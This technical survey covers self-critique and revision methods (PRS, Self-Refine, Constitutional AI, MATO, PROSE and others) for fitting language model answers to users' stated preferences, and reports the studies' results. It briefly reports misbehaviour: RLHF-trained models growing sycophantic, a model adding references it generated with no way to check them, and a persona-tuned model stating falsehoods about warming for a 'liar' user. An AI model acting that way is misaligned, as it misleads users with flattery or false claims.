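# Self-feedback and revision methods for steering language model outputs to user preferences

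## The task and the basic procedure

Self-feedback and revision methods are ways to get a language model to answer as a particular user wants. The user states a preference in ordinary words, such as "keep it short" or "cite your sources". The model writes a draft with this stated preference in its prompt, critiques where the draft falls short, and then revises it. Some papers call the critique "language feedback". It is self-feedback when the same model wrote the draft. None of these steps changes the model itself, though developers can later use the revisions as training data.

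### Sampling, scoring and judging answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

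π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Researchers call π the policy. Since each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature t, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Adding text to the prompt, such as a stated preference z, also changes the probabilities, but not the model's weights. With z in the prompt, the answer is drawn from π(y | x, z).

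A reward model is a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Equal scores mean each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Because the probability depends only on the difference between scores, a single score such as 0.8 can't be interpreted without another to compare it to.

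Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to the same prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. If three answers score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the user sees the second. The compute needed to generate answers grows with N, and because the draws are independent, later answers don't build on earlier ones.

To compare two systems, researchers often ask yet another language model, the judge, which of two answers is better. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, used GPT-4 as the judge and showed it every pair twice with the order swapped, because GPT-4 is prone to favouring an answer for its position. They counted a tie as half a win:

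win rate of A = (wins of A + ties/2) / (wins of A + wins of B + ties) × 100

If a tie counts as half a win, a system with 40 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties has a win rate of 56.25%. A win rate of 50% means that the judge had no overall preference. The reward model and the judge both assess answers, but the reward model is used to pick them and the judge to grade the method afterwards. If both favour long answers, a method can do well by producing long answers.

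### Why one averaged model cannot suit every user

Most chat models get their general manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons from many raters, fit one reward model to all the comparisons, and train the policy to score highly on it, while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to the model they started from. The reward model has no record of who preferred what. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that when raters disagree because they want different things, the best policy under this objective does not split the difference between them.

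If the starting model assigns two answers equal probability and a share p of raters prefers the first, the Bradley–Terry fit puts the difference in reward at log(p/(1 − p)). The optimal policy then gives the first answer odds of (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. With 80% of raters in favour and β = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the model writes the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and smaller values favour the majority's answer even more.

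*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a case where 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. The same formula gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favor of direct answers, so someone in the 40% would get the answer they like about one time in sixty. These figures describe a theoretical optimum, which real training may not reach, and they apply only if nothing in the prompt reveals what the user wants.

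A small simulation weakly supports the same conclusion. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters who favoured concise, detailed or technical answers, and fitted a single reward model to their choices. The model agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the other two about 41%. Separate reward models raised overall agreement from 46.9% to 67.9%. But 46.9% is worse than chance, which suggests that the single model was simply poor. The paper also calls one group the majority, although all three had 20 raters.

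Better evidence comes from real people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose among answers written to express different values, such as religious or secular ones. They then gave the same prompts to 21 models. The models' English answers clustered in one part of the range of values and matched only 41% of the human preferences. Drawing more answers helped little. On average across the models, a set of four contained at least one answer with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the prompt asked a model for four answers representing "diverse values", that figure rose to 60%. The models could therefore write the missing answers but seldom did so without being asked, which is a good reason to put the user's preference into the prompt. The study does not show that averaging caused the narrowness.

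### A worked example

*Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (Ye and Ng, 2024) introduces one such method, PRS. In the paper's example, a user asks what type of visual aid is best for depicting a timeline and states a preference for concise, accurate answers backed by reliable sources or references.

The model first receives the question with the preference appended. It drafts a numbered list whose first item is a timeline chart, described as a graphical representation of events or milestones in chronological order. The draft has no references.

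Next, the model receives the question, the draft and the preference, with an instruction to act as an impartial judge and suggest improvements in bullet points, each tied to a specific part of the draft. In its critique, the model suggests adding references or sources to support each claim and using smaller, more manageable sections.

The last prompt contains all of this text, the critique, and an instruction to return only an improved answer. The revision keeps the list, with the timeline chart first and a Gantt chart (a bar chart of a schedule) second, and adds a heading, "References". The first entry under it is Wikipedia's article "Timeline", with a web address.

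The revised answer includes the references the user asked for, but they may not support it. The procedure has no step for opening web pages, so the model wrote the references by sampling tokens, just as it wrote the draft. Even a real encyclopedia article on timelines may define the word without saying which chart depicts one best, which was the user's question. The user also asked for a concise answer, but neither point in the critique suggests a cut, and the references make the answer longer. A judge that only checked whether references were present would count this revision as a success.

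### Other ways of steering a model

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for fitting a model to its users into those that act during training and those that act while the model is answering. Drafting, criticising and revising can all happen while the model is answering. The procedure only requires sending text to the model and reading its output, so it works on a commercial model whose weights are secret, and the user can state a different preference with every question. The drawback is that the model has to generate more text for each answer.

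One alternative is to train a short set of vectors for each user, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *PRISM-X*. They learned each person's vectors from ratings that person had given chatbot answers two years earlier, and placed them in front of the prompt, while also training the shared model. Then 530 of these people talked to four models without knowing which was which: the personalised model, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings, an unmodified Llama model, and a model whose prompt described the user.

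The participants preferred both trained models to the prompted one, which is evidence against relying on prompts. But this result has limited bearing on critique and revision, because the prompts contained demographic facts or a profile compiled by GPT-4o, rather than a stated preference about the answer at hand, and no model revised its answers. The personalised model was only slightly better than the pooled one, so training for each user added little in this case. Both kinds of training made the models wordier and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree.

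Another approach alters the token probabilities while the model writes. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tested several such methods for matching each user's sensitivity to toxic language. In one, a classifier estimates how toxic each candidate token would make the text in six categories, and the software lowers the token's score in proportion, giving more weight to the categories to which the user is most sensitive. This gives direct control but requires access to the model's internal scores. *EXACT* (2026) also personalises during decoding, using preference attributes learned from pairs of answers.

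Diaconescu and colleagues found that putting guidance and examples in the prompt cut the distance to the user's target by 47%, compared with 29% to 35% for three decoding methods, which act while the model is writing. Part of the prompt's advantage came from making the text safer in general, and two of the three decoding methods were better at focusing on the categories that mattered to each user. The researchers also tried selecting the best of several finished answers, which cut the distance by about 30%. Selection can't do better than the best of those answers. Revision can, because it produces a new answer, but the new answer isn't guaranteed to be better.

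The critique can also come from a person. Jin and colleagues paid annotators to write critiques and revisions for 1,000 answers and trained an open model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, on them. The trained model then revised answers from ChatGPT, and the revisions had a win rate of 56.6% over the originals, with GPT-4 as judge. A human critic can supply facts and tastes that the model lacks, while self-feedback is limited to what the model can already produce. But human critics are too slow and expensive to use for every question. The two sources can be combined, as they were here, since the Falcon model wrote its own critiques after learning from the human ones.

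### Origins of the procedure

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used human demonstrations to train models at OpenAI to summarise texts, criticise the summaries and rewrite them. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique says it should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the game is Minecraft. Their main aim was to help human evaluators find flaws, and labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more of them. They also tested whether critiques improve revisions by comparing revisions written with and without one. Revising helped large models but did little for small ones. Revisions written with a critique were better than those written without one only when the model generated several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Generating several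 revisions without any critique and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well for a similar amount of computation.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human-written critiques with the model's own. They gave a model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then asked it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated this four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and then trained a model on the revisions. Their additions were the use of principles in ordinary language to steer the critique and the use of revisions as training data. However, the developer set the principles, which were the same for every user. They found that critiques made the revisions of small models less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. Many of the critiques they read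 were inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision was an improvement.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) also removed the training. A single model, given different prompts, drafted, criticised and revised its own work on tasks from dialogue to computer code. In 2024, Ye and Ng's PRS replaced the developer's principles in Constitutional AI with the user's own words. It also included those words in the prompt for the first draft, whereas Constitutional AI applied its principles only after a draft existed. PRS combined the loop with best-of-N sampling, so that a reward model chooses among many drafts and revisions. Ye and Ng too ran their method with and without the critique, on nine models, and found that the critique raised rewards for some models but not others.

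## Putting the preference into the first draft

Ye and Ng append the stated preference to the question, as a sentence such as "I prefer the response to be concise", so it shapes the first draft as well as the revision. Constitutional AI introduced its principles only at the critique stage, which suited a method meant to correct harmful answers. But a user who wants a short answer has no use for a long draft. When the prompt includes the preference, the first draft is usually closer to what the user asked for and needs less revision.

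### What the preference changes

The ratio π(y | x, z) / π(y | x) measures how much adding z changes the probability of an answer. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, use this ratio to score how well each token fits a preference:

R̂(yᵢ) = β log [π(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)]

A positive score means that the preference made the token more likely. A score near zero means that it made no difference.

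The formula comes from RLHF and its penalty β. At the optimum, the reward equals β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's, plus a constant. Luo and colleagues substitute the prompted model for the trained one. This is an approximation, because the prompted model has not been trained on that preference, and its quality is limited by how well the model interprets the words in z. The scores identified which preferences an answer served best and worst with 76% to 83% accuracy, judged against ratings by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

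### Forms of a stated preference

The shortest form is a single sentence about one quality, though even this can be worded in many ways. For their tests, Ye and Ng had GPT-4 write 20 versions of each of five preferences, including "I prefer my information served with a chuckle" for humour. A list of attributes can cover several qualities at once. Their "common preference" is for answers that are informative, precise, creative, detailed, relevant and in-depth, and it leaves the model to decide what to do when precision and creativity conflict. For summaries, they used a preference that is easier to check, with a limit of three sentences and a focus on three given keywords.

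A persona describes the user, and the model has to work out what such a person would want. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar et al., 2025) extracted personas from ordinary comparison data by asking a model why someone might prefer each of two answers. One question was whether brownies would be suitable for a school cake drive. Most people chose the answer that just said yes. The rejected answer added that the brownies might need individual packaging, and the model inferred that someone who preferred it would be practical and want logistical details. Given only the question, the two answers and a persona inferred by the largest Llama model, GPT-4o picked the answer the persona was meant to favor 91% of the time.

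A system message is text placed before the conversation, usually by an application's developer. It applies to every question that follows, so the user does not have to repeat the preference. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, wrote system messages that combine several preferences. One tells the model to act as a Python mentor for people who know basic programming, to show more than one way of solving a problem and to respect the ethics of coding.

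Many users would struggle to describe their own taste but have plenty of saved writing. PROSE, introduced in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025), infers the description from that writing. The model attempts the same writing task as the user, compares its text with the user's and edits z, its description of the user's preferences, to account for the differences. It then writes again with the new description in its prompt, for up to five rounds. This is a critique-and-revise loop applied to z rather than to the answer. Finally, the model splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", checks each part against the user's earlier samples and drops those that the samples don't support.

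Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested this on emails and summaries, with GPT-4o playing the user. A judge rated how far each text showed each of the user's true preferences, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to 2 (clearly shows it). Averaged over four models, the results were:

| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| No preference | −1.00 |
| Description inferred by PROSE | 1.07 |
| The user's writing samples | 1.37 |
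| Samples and inferred description | 1.49 |
| The user's true preference | 1.83 |

Prompting with the inferred description closes about 73% of the gap between prompting with no preference and prompting with the true one. The raw samples do better, but they take about ten times as many prompt tokens, and a user can't correct them as they could a sentence. The inferred descriptions also tend to miss the overall idea. When the true preference was to write in the style of a tweet, models often noted the emojis and the one or two hashtags instead.

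### How PRS made its preferences

The training questions for PRS came from Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset that contains no user preferences, so Ye and Ng had GPT-3.5 invent them. They compiled a list of 222 professions, such as software developer, bicycle courier and prison warden, and paired each question with one at random. They gave GPT-3.5 the question and the profession, and asked it to imagine being a user of an AI model and suggest one preference about the model's response. They then prompted it again to make the preference general enough to apply to other questions.

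The professions were meant to add variety, but the second step probably removed much of it. Ye and Ng print eight sample preferences, none written by a real user. Seven ask for concise answers, and none shows which profession it was based on. A preference that fits any question is convenient for training, but many other users are likely to share it.

For summaries, GPT-3.5 took the three keywords from the reference summary, the human-written text against which Ye and Ng later scored the model's output. Adding this preference to the prompt raised the average word-overlap score of an otherwise unchanged model from 22.80 to 26.80. Some of that gain must come from the keywords, because they reveal part of the reference's content. A real user's keywords would also give the model information, but they would not be copied from the text used for scoring.

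### Plain and preference-conditioned sampling

Ye and Ng compared their sampling methods on 100 questions with nine open models. Each method produced between 8 and 128 answers per question. They scored the answers with a reward model, UltraRM-13B, and averaged the three highest scores for each question. Preference-conditioned sampling, which only adds the common preference to the prompt, did substantially better than plain sampling.

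Adding a sentence to the prompt that states the user's preference can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If one in 50 answers generated without it suits the user, a batch of 16 has only a 28% chance of containing a suitable one, and an even chance takes about 34 answers. If stating the preference raises the share to one in two, a single answer gives the same even chance. Sampling without the preference relies on luck to produce what the user could have asked for, and it also needs a reward model to identify the suitable answer.

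The other reason, particular to this experiment, is that UltraRM-13B already gives higher scores to the detailed, comprehensive answers that the common preference requests. Ye and Ng therefore scored answers without showing the reward model the preference z, and they advise anyone who wants high rewards to put the reward model's preference into words. In effect, the prompt described the answers that the scorer rates highly. The result is good evidence that stating a preference moves the model's output in that direction, but weak evidence that the method would serve users with other tastes equally well, since the same scorer might well give lower scores to the short answers that most of the sample preferences call for.

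Preference-conditioned sampling is therefore the baseline that any revision method has to beat. PRS differs from plain sampling in both its prompt and its use of revision, and the prompt alone can produce a large gain. A fair test gives PRS and preference-conditioned sampling the same preference and the same number of answers. When Ye and Ng ran this test, PRS used half its answers for drafts and half for revisions. It received higher rewards than preference-conditioned sampling, and its lead grew with the number of answers, so revision did help, at least as measured by this reward model.

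### Vague, numerous and conflicting preferences

Some preferences barely change the draft. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that in an earlier benchmark, "clear" had little effect because models write clearly by default, and "skillful foreshadowing" had little because its meaning was uncertain. In both cases π(y | x, z) is close to π(y | x). They built their own benchmark from preferences that go against the default, which is partly why prompts without a preference scored as low as −1.00.

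Following several preferences at once is harder. Luo and colleagues took 945 questions, each with four preferences about things like style and the reader's background knowledge, and had GPT-4o score every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, listing the preferences in the prompt raised the share of answers scoring at least 3 on all four from 43% to 70%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the share rose from 25% to only 47%, so the measured success rate depends heavily on which model does the scoring.

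The model does worse as more preferences are added to the prompt. The average score was 4.31 with two preferences, 3.51 with six and 2.97 with ten. Part of this decline may be unavoidable, because Luo and colleagues drew the extra preferences at random from a list that includes both "concise" and "lengthy", and both "formal" and "informal", so some sets may have had no good answer.

When preferences conflict, a user might want to say which matters more. Luo and colleagues wrote numerical weights into the prompt, moving the balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. The answers were generally good, but the mix of the two qualities did not follow the weights consistently, so a model may have no reliable way to act on a numerical weight.

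Their own method, MATO, handles the balance outside the prompt. At each token, it runs the model with no preference, with all of them together and with each one separately. It adds up the score R̂ₖ that each preference k has earned so far, then shifts weight towards those that are behind:

wₖ = wₖ⁰ exp(−R̂ₖ/τ) / Σⱼ wⱼ⁰ exp(−R̂ⱼ/τ)

Here wₖ⁰ is the weight the user chose, and a larger τ keeps the weights closer to that choice. If two preferences start at 0.5 each and have scores of 2 and 1, then with τ = 1 their new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. MATO raises the next-token probabilities from each separate run to the power of that run's weight, then multiplies them together and by the probabilities from the run with all the preferences. Another 80 small updates strengthen the combined effect before the software draws the token.

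These are the average scores on the four-preference test, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Model | No preference | Preferences in prompt | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.58 | 2.78 | 2.99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 3.97 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.66 | 4.19 | 4.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.81 | 4.24 | 4.63 |

The prompt alone supplies more than four-fifths of the total improvement on the two 8-billion-parameter models and about half on the smallest and largest models. MATO slows the decline as preferences accumulate but doesn't prevent it, and it averages 3.15 with ten preferences. It also needs access to token probabilities and takes at least twice as long per token as prompting.

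High scores for following preferences do not guarantee a good answer. In one example from Luo and colleagues, the user asks for a sentence using the words bench, kid, line, ride and sit, and wants vivid imagery. The model returned "The bench kid line ride sit." both without the preferences and with them in the prompt. MATO's version began with the same words, then called this a vivid scene and described children on bicycles. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for style.

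Prompts have other limits. Xie and colleagues point out that a model can read only so much text at once, and that a fixed description may not keep up with a user whose needs change. Models can also lose track of a preference over a long conversation.

### Training models to follow stated preferences

If a model responds poorly to preferences in its prompt, developers can train it on prompts that contain them. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that open models handled unfamiliar system messages badly, and suspected that the cause was training with a single generic message such as "You are a helpful assistant." They built a dataset called the Multifaceted Collection. For each of about 66,000 questions, GPT-4 Turbo generated three sets of preferences, turned each into a system message and wrote an answer to suit it. This produced 197,000 examples in which the right answer to a question depends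 on the system message. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these examples to create Janus.

On 921 test cases with new system messages, Janus averaged 4.17 out of 5, against 3.93 for Mistral's own chat version and 4.10 for an early GPT-4. Lee and colleagues also trained versions of the model with parts of the data removed. A version trained on generally helpful answers without system messages scored 3.88, and one trained on the tailored answers without the messages scored 4.01. So a little over half of the gain from 3.88 to Janus's 4.17 came from showing the model the preference each answer was meant to satisfy.

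These scores call for caution. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training answers and judged the test, so it may have favored answers in its own style. Janus's score also fell only slightly when the researchers removed the system messages at test time. They took this as a sign of robustness, but if a model can do nearly as well on a test of following preferences without seeing them, the test must largely measure general quality.

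Balepur and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preferred and rejected answers, one with the inferred personas in its training prompts and one without. They then gave both versions a persona at test time. The version trained without personas sometimes ignored them, suggesting that a sober user hire a bartender for a party and giving ten ideas to someone who had asked for a small list. On a set of everyday dialogues, a judge compared how well the two versions suited the persona. For uncommon personas, drawn from rejected answers, the version trained with personas won 48% of comparisons and lost 30%. For common ones, it won 37% and lost 40%. Ordinary training already teaches a model what most people like, so on these dialogues only users with unusual tastes benefited from training with personas. On a set of advice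 questions, however, the gains were about equal for common and uncommon personas. The judge was a small open model that agreed with two of the researchers only 62% of the time, but ten students who wrote their own personas also found that the persona-trained model suited them better.

Training can also make a model follow a persona too closely. Balepur and colleagues asked their trained model for a memory aid for the word "venality" and told it the user was a food lover who enjoyed curry. It produced "venom curry", which doesn't help the user remember that the word means corruption. When the persona was a liar who wanted to mislead others, the model's answer to a question about global warming was that the rate of warming had been falling.

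## How the model criticises its own draft

A draft can miss part of what the user asked for even when the preference was in the prompt. In Ye and Ng's timeline example, the user wanted references and the draft had none. Before rewriting the draft, the model writes a critique that describes what it missed. The model samples this critique f from π(f | x, z, y₀), where the prompt contains the question x, the preference z and the draft y₀.

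### What the critic sees and returns

The critic in PRS reads the question, one draft and the stated preference, then responds with bullet points about particular parts of the draft. The prompt calls the draft an AI assistant's "reference answer" and doesn't indicate that the model wrote it. For summaries, the critic also receives the article, and its points must refer to both the article and the summary.

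This prompt doesn't give the model the option of leaving the draft alone, so the model will probably list changes even when the draft already suits the user. PRS also samples only one critique of the chosen draft and uses it for every revision, so if the critique is mistaken, all the revisions start from the same mistake.

A critic can return scores as well as suggestions. For conversation, Madaan and colleagues had the critic in Self-Refine rate each reply out of 3 on ten qualities, including relevance, informativeness, safety and fluency, with a reason for each rating. In an example from their prompt, a speaker mentions an interest in table tennis, and the draft reply says it sounds fun and is a good way to socialise. The critic gives this 20 out of 30 overall, with 3 for relevance but 1 for informativeness because it contains nothing about the game or how to play it. The revised reply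 asks whether the speaker has tried the game and suggests beginners' tutorials. The researchers chose these ten qualities and applied them to every conversation, whereas the critic in PRS works from one user's own sentence.

### Self-Refine

Self-Refine uses one model and three prompts, for drafting, critique and revision. Each prompt contains a few worked examples of its step. If p stands for a prompt and t counts the rounds, the procedure is:

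y₀ ∼ π(· | p_draft, x)

fₜ ∼ π(· | p_critique, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ ∼ π(· | p_revise, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The model receives only the latest version when it criticises its draft, but it receives every earlier version and critique when it revises, which should help it avoid repeating a mistake. It repeats these two steps until it reaches a set number of rounds, at most four in the main experiments, or until the critique contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score.

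These formulas contain no stated preference z. The researchers conveyed what they wanted through the examples, which they wrote so that critiques would be specific (pointing to the words at fault) and actionable (proposing a change). In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The critique is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the revised program uses.

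Madaan and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. For three of the tasks, a model acting as judge compared the Self-Refine answer with an answer that the same model had written in a single pass. These are the percentages of comparisons that each side won, with ties making up the rest:

| Task | GPT-3.5, single pass / Self-Refine | ChatGPT, single pass / Self-Refine | GPT-4, single pass / Self-Refine |
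|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 36.4 / 63.6 | 40.1 / 59.9 | 25.4 / 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 8.8 / 30.4 | 11.4 / 43.2 | 3.8 / 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 / 56.4 | 27.2 / 37.2 | 30.4 / 56.0 |

On the other four tasks, each answer had a score of its own, so the figures show a change from one method to the other:

| Task and measure (%) | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
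| Programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Well-named variables in code | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Text covering 20 to 30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 points, but this average mixes the two kinds of figure. It counts GPT-4's conversation result as a gain of 49.2 points, the difference between 25.4% and 74.6%, although these are the win rates of the first draft and the revision in the same comparison. A win rate of 74.6% is 24.6 points above an even split.

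Self-Refine still improved GPT-4's conversational replies. When people compared 100 pairs, they preferred the Self-Refine version in 54 and the single-pass version in 16, a win rate of 69% with ties counted as half. The single-pass prompt named the same ten qualities as the critic's prompt, so the gain did not come merely from telling the model what to aim for. The researchers note that the Self-Refine replies were generally more elaborate, so length may explain some of the preference.

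Results in mathematics barely improved because the critic seldom found anything wrong. ChatGPT's critiques identified no errors in 94% of instances, although about a quarter of its answers were incorrect. A wrong solution can look consistent throughout, and the error may be in a single line. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed revision, GPT-3.5 improved from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%. Part of this gain comes from leaving correct solutions unrevised, so the loop can't spoil them.

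Madaan and colleagues also read 35 successes and 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. Bad critiques caused nearly all the failures. In 33% of them the critique misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The reviser mishandled a good critique in only 6%. But a third of the successes also followed a partly wrong critique, so a reviser can sometimes do well despite flawed feedback.

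### Whether the critique is needed

If the reviser can succeed with a faulty critique, it might succeed with none. Madaan and colleagues tested this by replacing the specific critique with a generic one, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", or by removing it and letting the model revise anyway:

| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing sentiment (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
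| Inventing acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Making programs faster (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |

Only the result for sentiment is clear. For acronyms, the highest and lowest scores differ by 8.4 points, and the paper reports a margin of error of about 8 points for each score. For programs, the gap is 2.7 points and the margin about 3.5. A separate experiment on code provides more evidence that the critique helps. Two rounds of revision raised the share of programs made faster from 9.7% to 10.4% without a critique and to 15.6% with one.

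Ye and Ng tested a case closer to that of a user with a stated preference, and the critique raised rewards for only some of the nine models. PRS did better than preference-conditioned sampling both with and without the critique. Even without it, the reviser's prompt contained the preference and an instruction to fit the answer to it. Ye and Ng point out that a critique also makes the process more transparent, because a reader can see what the model set out to change. That transparency is useful only if the reviser acts on the critique, and when Madaan and colleagues examined a sample of revised conversations, about a quarter of the revisions did not follow the critique.

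A later experiment removed even more of the procedure. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM using Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, gave models a fixed instruction, "Please generate a better response", with no critique. In one condition the instruction followed the model's first answer, and in the other it followed the question directly, with no draft at all. These are the win rates over the model's ordinary answers:

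| Model | Question and instruction | Question, draft and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 66.7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.2% | 95.2% |

Without a draft, this is just preference-conditioned sampling with a very general preference for a better answer. The wording did matter in another test, on a Llama model that Ma and colleagues had trained on human preferences. Asking for a "better" response after the draft raised the average reward from 1.21 to 1.34, while asking for "another" response raised it only to 1.23 and asking for a "worse" one lowered it to 1.09.

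They also measured what the draft contributes, using a Llama model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They calculated the model's loss, the average of −log π per token, on pairs of human-ranked answers. A lower loss means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. The loss was 2.283 with only the question in the prompt, 2.262 with the instruction added, and 2.171 with the instruction and the other answer from the pair. Compared with the question alone, the typical probability of a token rose by about 2% with the instruction and 12% with both additions. Much of the larger increase may come from words that two answers to the same question share.

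Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a riddle about what runs around a yard without moving. The model first answers "A fence" and then, when asked for something better, explains at length why a fence fits. The short answer was correct, and a user who had asked for brevity would prefer it. The researchers acknowledge that their measures tend to favour longer responses. They also did not compare the fixed instruction with a real critique, so their results show that revision can work without a critique, but not whether one would improve the results further.

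These findings are compatible given the critique's role. A self-written critique contains no outside information, because the model writes it from the same question, preference and draft that the reviser can read. But it can set a direction for the revision and identify in advance where the draft falls short. When the reviser's prompt already contains the preference, as in PRS, or the word "better", as in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the reviser has a direction without a critique. The sentiment task may have failed without one because only the critique gave the reviser the instruction to push the review further towards the opposite sentiment.

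Diagnosing a draft's flaws should help most when they are hard to notice while writing but easy to find by checking. For example, if a text has to cover 30 concepts, a critic can go through the list and name the missing ones. In mathematics, the 2023 models needed a diagnosis but couldn't produce a reliable one. If an answer only needs more detail, there may be little to diagnose. This account also fits the earlier finding by Saunders and colleagues that critiques helped only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful.

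PRS's results may also be mixed because all its revisions follow the same critique. This probably makes the revisions more alike, and using a reward model to choose among similar answers improves the output less. Ye and Ng did not test this explanation.

### Criteria for a particular user

When a user has not stated a preference, the critic needs some other source of criteria. *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) derives them from the user's past choices to personalise story plots. It first prompts a model to imagine being a psychologist and write six to nine observations about the user's personality and motives, based on stories the user has rated. The same model then plays the user and turns these observations into a rubric of three to five criteria for judging a story.

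Still playing the user, the model scores a draft from 1 to 10 on each criterion, gives a reason and suggests a change. The prompt tells it to treat 5 as typical, to save 9 and 10 for exceptional cases and to add no criteria of its own. The model then revises the plot using a separate prompt, for up to seven rounds. Ueda and Takayanagi left the user's tastes out of the first draft so that any personalisation would come from the critique.

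The researchers tested the method on two datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. In PerDOC, the model received only the user's preference between two plots on one quality, such as surprise. In PerMPST, it received four film synopses with the user's reviews and ratings. The researchers also ran versions without the rubric, and versions in which the critic received the raw history instead of the psychologist's description.

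On PerDOC, the full method won 83% of comparisons with Self-Refine, which used a fixed rubric for general story quality, and 67% with a model that simply had the user's history in its drafting prompt. The full method's own rubric made most of the difference. Versions with it beat versions without it in 69% of comparisons when the critic had the description and in 86% when the critic had the raw history. With the rubric in place, the description added almost nothing, with a win rate of 51%.

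When the critic had the raw history but no rubric, the revised plots won only 41% of comparisons with plots from the model that had the history in its drafting prompt. In that case, critique and revision did not make up for leaving the preference out of the drafting prompt. But the two approaches can work together. When the researchers put the psychologist's description in the drafting prompt and then applied the full method, the revised plots won 96% of comparisons with the drafts.

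These percentages make the results look clearer than they were. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and Ueda and Takayanagi discarded a comparison if the judge's choice changed with the order. On average they discarded 499 of 955 comparisons. Counting those as ties would reduce a win rate of 67% to about 58%. The judge was also a small model that matched human choices only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

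On PerMPST, the rubric did not help. GPT-4o, acting as the user, gave an average rating of 7.49 with the description, whether or not the rubric was added. With the raw history, the average was 7.53 without a rubric and 7.36 with one. Ueda and Takayanagi suggest that these synopses are too short to leave much room for improvement and that model judges tend to give similar scores to everything. Either may be true, but only one dataset provides evidence that the rubric is essential.

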